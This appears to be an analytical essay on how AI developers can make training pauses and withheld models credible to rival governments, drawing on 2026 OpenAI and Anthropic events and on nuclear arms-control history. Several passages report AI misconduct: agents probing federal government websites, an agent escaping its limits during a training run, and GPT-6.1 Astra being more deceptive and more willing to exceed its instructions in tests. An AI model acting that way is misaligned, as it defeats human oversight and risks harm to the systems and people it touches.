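The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

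A second concern arose while OpenAI was still tightening its security. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what precautions a model needs. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules.

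The reasons for the two-week halt were hard to follow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. But on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the halt as a step taken after the break-in to secure its training systems. The finding on Astra probably better explains why other work stayed on hold longer.

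| What OpenAI did | When it happened | When OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | After the July break-in | August 18 |
| Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | August 7 | August 7 |
| Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run | August 28 | September 1 |
| Paused training, testing and tool use for its newest models | September 25 | September 25 |
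| Resumed training and internal use of those models | By October 23 | October 23 |

By the time OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt, some of the training had already resumed. Its staff had said at a security conference in early August that the company was deliberately slowing research, but had not given these details. A government worried about OpenAI's models could not have taken much comfort from a halt it heard about so late.

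The restart on August 28 matters more for how much warning a rival gets. OpenAI had said ten days earlier that its largest run was on hold, and it reported the restart four days later. During those four days, a rival relying on the hold would have wrongly believed the run was still paused. The rival would probably still have had time to respond, since a large run takes time and the developer then has to test the model. But it would have had that time only because OpenAI chose to publish the date.

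#### What the first pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing. That is little for a company with reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for a Chinese business news outlet, took the revenue figure from foreign press reports.

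The delay was probably the larger sacrifice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, according to 刘. So the company gave up something valuable, but outsiders could not easily tell how much.

OpenAI continued much of its work, including serving customers, developing products for them, and doing smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. It moved safety research into the new, more secure systems first. After August 28, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

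#### Who checked

OpenAI planned to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test what Astra could do, but those tests would not have shown whether training had stopped. The company announced no outside check on the pause itself, although it said it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* observed that the pause had no referee. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans.

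OpenAI also decided when to resume. It concluded on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out that month.

#### The autumn pause and the shelved release

On September 25, OpenAI stopped work on its newest models again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behavior by its agents on federal government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to pause again as other problems came up.

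The second pause did not affect the public ChatGPT service or OpenAI's API, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. This time OpenAI also said it would not restart the run in which an agent had escaped its limits, but would begin a new one with more safeguards.

Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessors and more willing to go beyond its instructions. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models.

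The cancellation was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI shelved only one version and kept the means to make another. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that OpenAI would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and that everyone else had to take the company's word that it would fix the faults and contain the model in the meantime.

OpenAI announced that it was training again four weeks after the second pause began, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that employees had resumed using the models internally. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger thezvi reported.

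A customer might reasonably see this as a company fixing a faulty product. A rival that had taken the cancellation as a sign that OpenAI was slowing down would have had less than two months before OpenAI released a successor to the public, and even less time before OpenAI's own staff had one.

### Making restraint slower to undo

A developer can lengthen the warning margin by making its restraint harder to end. The simplest way is to promise restraint for a fixed term. In the 60-day example, the foreign government knows it has until day 60 to respond, as long as the developer keeps its word. But the margin shrinks as the end approaches, and on the last day the government is no better off than it would be without the promise. The developer could instead keep the block in place until someone explicitly orders it lifted, which would be closer to positive control.

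Fixed terms are also weak if the developer can rewrite them. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in a February 2026 policy update, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, the same month it was pausing work on Astra under that framework. Both companies had reasons for the changes, but a rival could not treat either policy as fixed.

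#### Advance notice

The developer could promise to give the rival 30 days' notice before lifting a block. This would raise the margin in the table from about two days to about 32, but only if the developer keeps its promise.

Arms treaties also use notice periods. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles. It gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. The notice period did not save the treaty, but it gave Russia half a year to decide what to do. Eisenhower promised to announce any new nuclear tests but did not say how far in advance. An announcement is of little use if it can come at the last moment, as in 1961, when Khrushchev gave two days' notice before Soviet tests resumed.

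A strict notice period could cause harm in an emergency. If hackers attacked a hospital on day 40 of the period, the people defending it might need the blocked function that night. The developer could allow exceptions and require an outside body that both sides trusted to approve each one, but a rival would worry about how often they were used.

#### Dismantling something

A developer can also give up something it would need time to rebuild. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability takes longer to reverse than adding a classifier, but only if the developer doesn't keep the old weights, since it could switch back to them in minutes.

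To make a training pause harder to undo, the developer could lease its chips to an unrelated company for six months. It would earn some money, and to restart early it would have to find other chips or buy out the lease, which others might notice. The lease would need to stop the developer from quietly using the chips through that company. The developer could also abandon a half-trained model, as OpenAI did in September, although a second attempt would probably go faster.

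#### Breakout time

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran measured this kind of delay by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The negotiators aimed to keep it above a year. Iran put about two-thirds of its enrichment centrifuges into monitored storage, shipped out most of its enriched uranium, and filled a reactor core with concrete.

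The Iran nuclear deal slowed Iran's path to a bomb even though the deal failed. The United States left in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, which inspectors could report because they were still there. Iran could not immediately return to a short breakout time, the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put that time at about 12 days.

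Some advocates of an AI pause would set its limits the same way, allowing models only up to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to build something gravely dangerous. Governments could lower the permitted level, or the number of chips a developer may hold, if someone found a faster way to train models.

If inspectors need six months to notice a secret project and governments need another year to stop it, a breakout time of two years leaves six months to spare. But if that estimate is wrong and the project needs only one year, it will finish six months before governments can stop it.

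Such an error is much more likely with AI than with uranium. A capable model helps its developer build the next one, so the later stages of development may go faster than the earlier ones, whereas enriching half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half easier to enrich. Breakout time would also shrink during the pause if other developers published better methods or released models that anyone could download.

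Breakout time, or how long it would take to undo a restraint, suits a treaty between states better than a single developer's gesture. A developer that has blocked a dangerous ability in a finished model can remove the block in minutes. To offer a long breakout time, it would have to stop well before building the model its rival feared.

### What slower reversal costs

Every method that makes restraint more credible also makes it more expensive if the rival does not respond. Suppose the 60-day block costs the developer $1 million a day and the foreign government never responds. If the developer can lift the block at once, it loses $60 million. If it has to give 30 days' notice and waits until day 60 to do so, it loses $90 million. If it must also spend 60 days rebuilding something it dismantled, it loses $150 million.

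The expected cost of the notice period depends on how likely the government is to reply. If the chance of a reply is 40%, there is a 60% chance that the notice period costs the developer $30 million, which adds $18 million to the expected cost of the offer. The developer could save that money by giving notice on day 30, but then the government would still be deciding how to respond when it learned that the block was ending.

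Restraint that is slow to undo disadvantages a developer even more if a competitor does not pause. If the developer has leased out its chips for six months, the competitor may be a whole model ahead by the time they return. A developer might therefore accept a long notice period before unblocking one function but refuse almost any delay in restarting its training.

Osgood's advice to enlarge each step as the rival responds offers a compromise. The developer could start by promising a week's notice before lifting its restrictions, extend that to a month once the government had handed over the hospital records, and dismantle something only after several exchanges. This limits what the developer can lose if the rival never responds. But it also makes the restraint easiest to undo at the start of the dispute, when the rival trusts the developer least.

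## How rivals read restraint they cannot check

Even if a developer makes its restraint slow to undo, a rival government may be unable to see inside its data centers. The rival's officials then have to interpret the restraint, starting from what they already believe about the developer and its country. Theories of costly signaling usually assume that everyone who sees such a signal draws the same conclusion from it. Political scientists have tested this assumption on several thousand people and found that it often fails.

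### Who believes a costly gesture

In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun reported two survey experiments on the American public that used the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as their case. They found that costly signals mostly persuaded the people who needed reassurance least. People who had distrusted Iran from the start hardly changed their minds, so the signals left Americans more divided about Iran.

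Different starting beliefs alone cannot explain this result. A suspicious rival doubts the sender and also doubts that the gesture was hard to fake. Suppose one official thinks there is a 60% chance that a foreign developer is sincere, and another puts the chance at 10%. Both learn of a restriction that multiplies the odds of sincerity by 9, like the one the government could check in the earlier example. The first official's estimate rises to 93% and the second's to 50%, so they end up slightly closer together. But if the second official suspects that an insincere developer would have done almost the same thing, the multiplier is only 1.1, and that official's estimate rises to just 11%. The two then disagree far more than they did at the start.

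People also judge hostile and friendly acts by different standards. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials react similarly, a developer that carelessly lifts a block for an afternoon could lose more trust than it gained by keeping it in place for a month.

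People who send costly signals tend to overestimate their effect on others. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which some participants sent signals and others received them. Senders randomly given a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to sink costs to show it, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected. Quek studied threats, so the result applies only indirectly to reassurance. Still, a developer that gives up a month of sales could easily make the same mistake, because it knows exactly how much the restraint cost and its rival does not.

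### What a broken promise costs

A tied-hands cost seems to work better, at least when the audience finds out about the breach. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. They read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments.

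Americans judged a rival more harshly than an ally for much the same behavior. Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of people who thought they would probably believe the country's next promise fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan was not statistically significant.

Chinese officials would therefore probably punish an American AI company for a broken promise more heavily than its customers or allied governments would. That makes the promise more believable, because the company has more to lose by breaking it. But the company would also find it harder to recover from an honest change of policy, since the officials would be more likely to blame bad character than circumstances. A more encouraging result is that people still wanted to cooperate on matters of mutual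 concern with a country whose word they doubted on other issues.

Takei was extending a March 2018 experiment in which 1,028 Americans played a policy adviser in an imagined 2025 crisis. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promised peaceful relations afterward. Some participants were told that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Some were also told that China was militarily stronger than the United States in the region, and others that it was weaker.

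A record of restraint raised people's confidence in China's assurance from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, and made them about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Greater Chinese strength lowered confidence in the assurance by about 0.18 points, though it made China's threat more believable. These effects were small, and China's record accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's trust in the assurance.

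If strength makes assurances harder to believe, the developers with the most capable models have the most trouble reassuring others, even though their restraint matters most. A good record helps, but few AI developers have one that a foreign government would recognize. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, and a Chinese official looking for a precedent would easily find that decision.

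A tied-hands cost also depends on the rival realizing that the sender will bear it. Historians doubt that Khrushchev thought much about the political damage Kennedy would have suffered at home for backing down over Cuba. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), 1,404 Americans read about a foreign leader who might threaten a US base. Those who learned that the leader had made the threat and then done nothing expected approval among the leader's own people to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if the leader had stayed silent. The drop was about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader. So people did understand that a foreign leader loses approval at home by making an empty threat, whereas Quek's receivers had not responded to sunk costs as their senders hoped.

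If the same is true of assurances, a Chinese official could understand that breaking a promise would embarrass Anthropic, but would still have to believe that someone could discover the breach.

### From survey respondents to governments

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who do not decide how a government responds to a foreign company. Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups reacted significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7%), according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. This evidence would be stronger if all the experiments had changed people's minds, because an experiment that affects neither group will show no difference between them, even if they think differently. Guntermann and Lenz therefore wanted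 more experiments with clear effects before anyone concluded with confidence that elites and the public respond alike. They did confirm that the two groups' political attitudes and decisions are strongly correlated.

In an experiment reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament thought another country was. The public reacted in the same way. But the politicians differed a great deal in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy, rather than their military or political experience, explained those differences.

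Governments also decide in groups. A large experiment listed by Kertzer found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. In a small group, the first impression may therefore matter more than any later signal. If a developer announces restraint in the third week of a dispute, the committee judging it may have already made up its mind.

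Governments would probably react in the same direction as the survey respondents, since the politicians in the Israeli study reacted much as the public did. The size of the effects would probably differ, because officials have intelligence reports and professional advisers, and they suffer if they guess wrong. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that what the adversary sacrifices or risks in making them cannot explain why policymakers believe some and not others. The experiments also took place in the United States and Israel and concerned states, so applying them to a Chinese ministry's view of an American company assumes that the findings hold in China and for companies.

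Taking the other side's perspective does not reliably help. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on competition between the United States and China, warns that doing so can amplify a conflict instead of resolving it. Americans tend to assume that others think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to view the other side as an adversary. A Chinese analyst who tries hard to imagine why an American company would restrain itself may come up with more sinister reasons.

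### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87

A sincere pause that required sacrifice has failed to persuade a rival before, even though the rival could largely check it. In late July 1985, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined.

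The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, which officials called propaganda, and invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada. Officials said the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests beforehand and did not need to test for a while, while the United States still had new weapons to develop. They also argued that any country relying on nuclear weapons had to keep testing them, and they suspected Moscow of breaking an earlier limit on the size of underground explosions.

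Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway, as Osgood would have advised. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during it.

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences without negotiations between the two governments. Its scientists would install seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would get similar stations near the American site in Nevada. By July the first American instruments were running at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometers from the test site, although Soviet leaders had for decades treated foreign monitoring on their territory as spying.

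The stations weakened one American argument, that Moscow would never allow monitoring inside the Soviet Union. They also gave scientists better data on how shock waves travel through the rock around the site, which scientists needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. In Congress, the stations helped advocates of a test ban. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, on condition that Moscow accepted monitoring. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

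But the seismometers did not change the administration's policy, because the administration doubted Gorbachev's motives and wanted to continue its own tests. Secret Soviet testing was not its chief complaint, and American stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect all but small explosions. A record showing no tests in Kazakhstan was consistent with a sincere wish to end testing, but also with the Soviet Union having finished its tests and wanting to embarrass the United States.

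In December 1986, Moscow announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26, ending a pause of nearly 19 months. Moscow gave much fairer notice than Khrushchev had in 1961. The Soviet authorities had the private American monitoring stations switched off during Soviet tests, so the monitoring lasted only as long as the host government found it useful.

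The longer-term effects are harder to judge. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The private stations had shown that such visits were practical. In 1990 the two governments ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of explosions. By then, though, Gorbachev had accepted inspections of missile bases and begun withdrawing from Afghanistan, which gave Americans better reasons to revise their opinion of him.

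A developer could repeat the seismometer experiment by inviting independent scientists to confirm that it had stopped a training run. This would help reassure a rival that doubted the pause was real, but would do little to reassure one that believed the developer had paused but thought it had just finished its most important run or was trying to impress investors.

### A Chinese reading of Anthropic's call

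On June 17, 2026, five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance center in Shanghai published an analysis of Anthropic's call for a verified, joint pause, which had appeared less than two weeks earlier. They addressed the technical argument but devoted much of the analysis to why the company had issued the call.

Their main evidence was the timing. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed confidentially for a share offering on June 1 and published its proposal three days later. Safety set the company apart from its competitors, so a reminder of it could raise its share price. The proposal also contained figures on how much of Anthropic's code its models now wrote. Researchers at Fudan University pointed out that investors could read these warnings about AI's progress as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology.

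They made several other charges:

- Anthropic asked others to slow down but offered only a vague willingness to do so itself, and it released Fable 5 five days later.
- Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which has since gathered more than 30,000 signatures.
- A pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would prolong Anthropic's lead.
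- Its two limits on military use mainly protected Americans, while its engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations.

Some of these charges are weaker than others. The release of Fable 5 did not contradict the proposal, which asked for a joint pause. Amodei could have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported one in 2026 because the models had become far more capable. A ban on fully autonomous weapons protects the people they would target, who in an American war would mostly be foreigners. The charge about the share offering is harder to dismiss, but a sincere company might also plan to sell shares, so the offering proves little about the company's sincerity.

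The charge about work for the National Security Agency is the most relevant to reassurance because it concerns what Anthropic might help do to China. The proposal did not address it.

The researchers also argued that nobody could verify a pause, since no independent body or common standard existed to check one. They noted that on May 1 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks. This hid more of the work from outsiders. They added that AI changes so fast that several generations of models might pass before governments finished negotiating a pause.

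Anthropic and its Chinese critics largely agreed about the facts. Both thought that a pause would be hard to check and that a company pausing alone would fall behind. Anthropic concluded that the world should build a way to check, while Fudan University's researchers concluded that Anthropic risked little by proposing something nobody could yet carry out, and that such initiatives might become tools in the competition between states.

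They read the limits on access to Mythos Preview with similar suspicion. In their account, Anthropic held the model back to demonstrate its commitment to safety, while implying that the danger was growing and that Anthropic had the means to deal with it. They also listed NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the organizations with access. A Chinese reader would almost certainly notice that the company considered the model too dangerous for the public but suitable for a Western military alliance.

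Five academics do not speak for the Chinese government, and Chinese accounts of American restraint have differed. When OpenAI paused for the second time in September, Chinese state television's headline attributed the pause to a series of incidents in which AI had got out of control. A Chinese business outlet had linked the first pause to investors' disappointment with OpenAI's growth. Both were news reports, not official positions, but they gave Chinese readers a technical explanation and a commercial one for OpenAI's pauses.

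Military planners may care less about a company's motives for restraint than about what the restraint reveals. If a company says its model is too good at breaking into computers to release, a foreign officer learns that the United States probably has such a model. This news is more alarming when the company's reason for holding the model back is more convincing. Gorbachev's moratorium did not have this side effect, because everyone already knew what Soviet bombs could do.

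Some Americans interpret Chinese caution in the same way. Gordon Goldstein, a technology and security scholar, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that China's interest in AI safeguards was largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. He thought Anthropic was right to raise the alarm, but noted that its analysis of how to manage self-improving AI never mentioned China. Each side can therefore explain the other's talk of safety as a way to win the race. If both do, even a sincere proposal from either country will tend to confirm the other's suspicions.

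### Readings at home

The Fudan researchers could quote Americans to support their suspicions. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Anthropic was comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it. He thought the company wanted the government to protect its position and hold back cheaper open-source competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

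Others doubted the danger itself. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned programming tools that worked faster under human supervision, not systems that could improve themselves. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world they would need to do so. If Marcus and LeCun are right, a developer that offers to pause before AI improves itself gives up little, since it may never have to pause.

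These critics had interests too. Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor, and Sacks had been arguing with the company over regulation since 2025. But a foreign government may doubt the company even if it thinks these critics are biased, because it can see that people who know the company well do not take it at its word. A developer that wants to reassure a rival is therefore also addressing its critics at home, because the rival will read their reactions.

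OpenAI's own pause that summer was better received, at least by Helen Toner. She had reason to be skeptical, having voted to remove Altman as chief executive when she sat on OpenAI's board in 2023. According to Axios, she called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, not whether they all accept a delay of some fixed length. Praise from a former opponent is better evidence than praise from an ally, because an ally is more likely to praise the pause whatever its merits.

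Her standard works better for safety than for reassuring rivals. Pausing for as long as the work requires is sensible engineering, but a rival cannot tell in advance when the pause will end, and the developer alone decides when it has had enough time.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and added that more of its researchers would leave if it did not pause. The company had already lost several senior people, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. So OpenAI may have paused both because it was worried about its models and because it needed to keep the staff who were worried. A friendly observer could take this as a sign that employees were keeping the company honest, and a hostile one that the company was in trouble.

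Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing share offerings at the time. Researchers at Fudan University treated Anthropic's offering as a motive for talking about safety. A pause by OpenAI could have deterred investors who wanted faster growth or attracted those who feared an accident. The offerings fit every explanation, so they cannot help an observer choose one.

### Telling the explanations apart

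A government that sees a developer hold back a model has at least five possible explanations. The developer may be worried about safety, or it may be marketing itself. The model may not work properly. The law may require the developer to hold it back. Or the developer may be short of money, chips or staff and be presenting a setback as a decision. These explanations can overlap, as they probably did at OpenAI, but they lead an observer to expect different things.

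| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The limit covers the developer's own staff, and ends when the model passes a stated test | Internal work on the dangerous ability continues |
| Marketing | The announcement comes with a product launch or share sale, and costs few sales | The developer loses important customers |
| Technical trouble | The limit follows a fault or accident and ends after a repair | Selected partners use the same model without difficulty |
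| Legal compulsion | The limit starts with a government order and ends when the order does | The limit began earlier, or the government objects to it |
| Weakness | The developer is also cutting staff, projects or computing contracts | It is growing and ahead of its competitors |

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 began and ended with the government's controls, so an observer could learn almost nothing from it about what Anthropic would do voluntarily. An observer could learn much more from the company's refusal to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, which was largely its own choice.

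The limit on Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. Partners used the model successfully, so it evidently worked, and Anthropic was growing fast, which makes weakness an unlikely reason. The remaining possible motives are safety and marketing, and either would lead a company to announce that its model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI's pauses followed real accidents, which suggests both technical trouble and safety concerns. The difference between those two may not matter much to a customer, but it matters to a rival because a developer that stops only for repairs will start again as soon as it has made them.

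Some features of a restriction can distinguish between the explanations better than others. Suppose an official first thinks all five are equally likely to be the developer's main motive. The developer then extends its restriction to its own staff, and an outsider confirms this. The official thinks a developer would do so 60% of the time if its main motive were safety, 50% if it were technical trouble, 20% if it were legal compulsion, and 10% in each of the other two cases. The chance that safety is the main motive rises from 20% to 40%, but the chance that it is technical trouble also rises, to 33%.

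Next, the developer names the test that will end the restriction and lets the official's own experts run it. Suppose a developer would do this 50% of the time if its motive were safety, 20% if it were marketing or legal compulsion, and 10% if it were technical trouble or weakness. The official's estimate that the motive is safety rises to 71%, and the estimate for technical trouble falls to 12%. The developer needed both features because the first made marketing much less likely and the second made technical trouble much less likely. The calculation assumes that the two features are independent once the official knows the motive. That may be too generous, because a developer that accepts one kind of check may find the next one easier.

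Poor timing can undermine an otherwise convincing restriction. If a developer pauses just after completing a large training run, a rival can raise the objection Washington raised in 1985. The developer would do better to stop partway through a run, while it still has something to lose. It can also avoid announcing the pause near a product launch or share sale, although that may be hard for a company that launches products every few weeks.

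A rival that thinks the developer is struggling may press harder, so the developer has a reason to show that it could resume at any time. But the chips, staff and half-finished models that prove this are also what the rival fears. Gorbachev had less of this problem because nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could explode another bomb.
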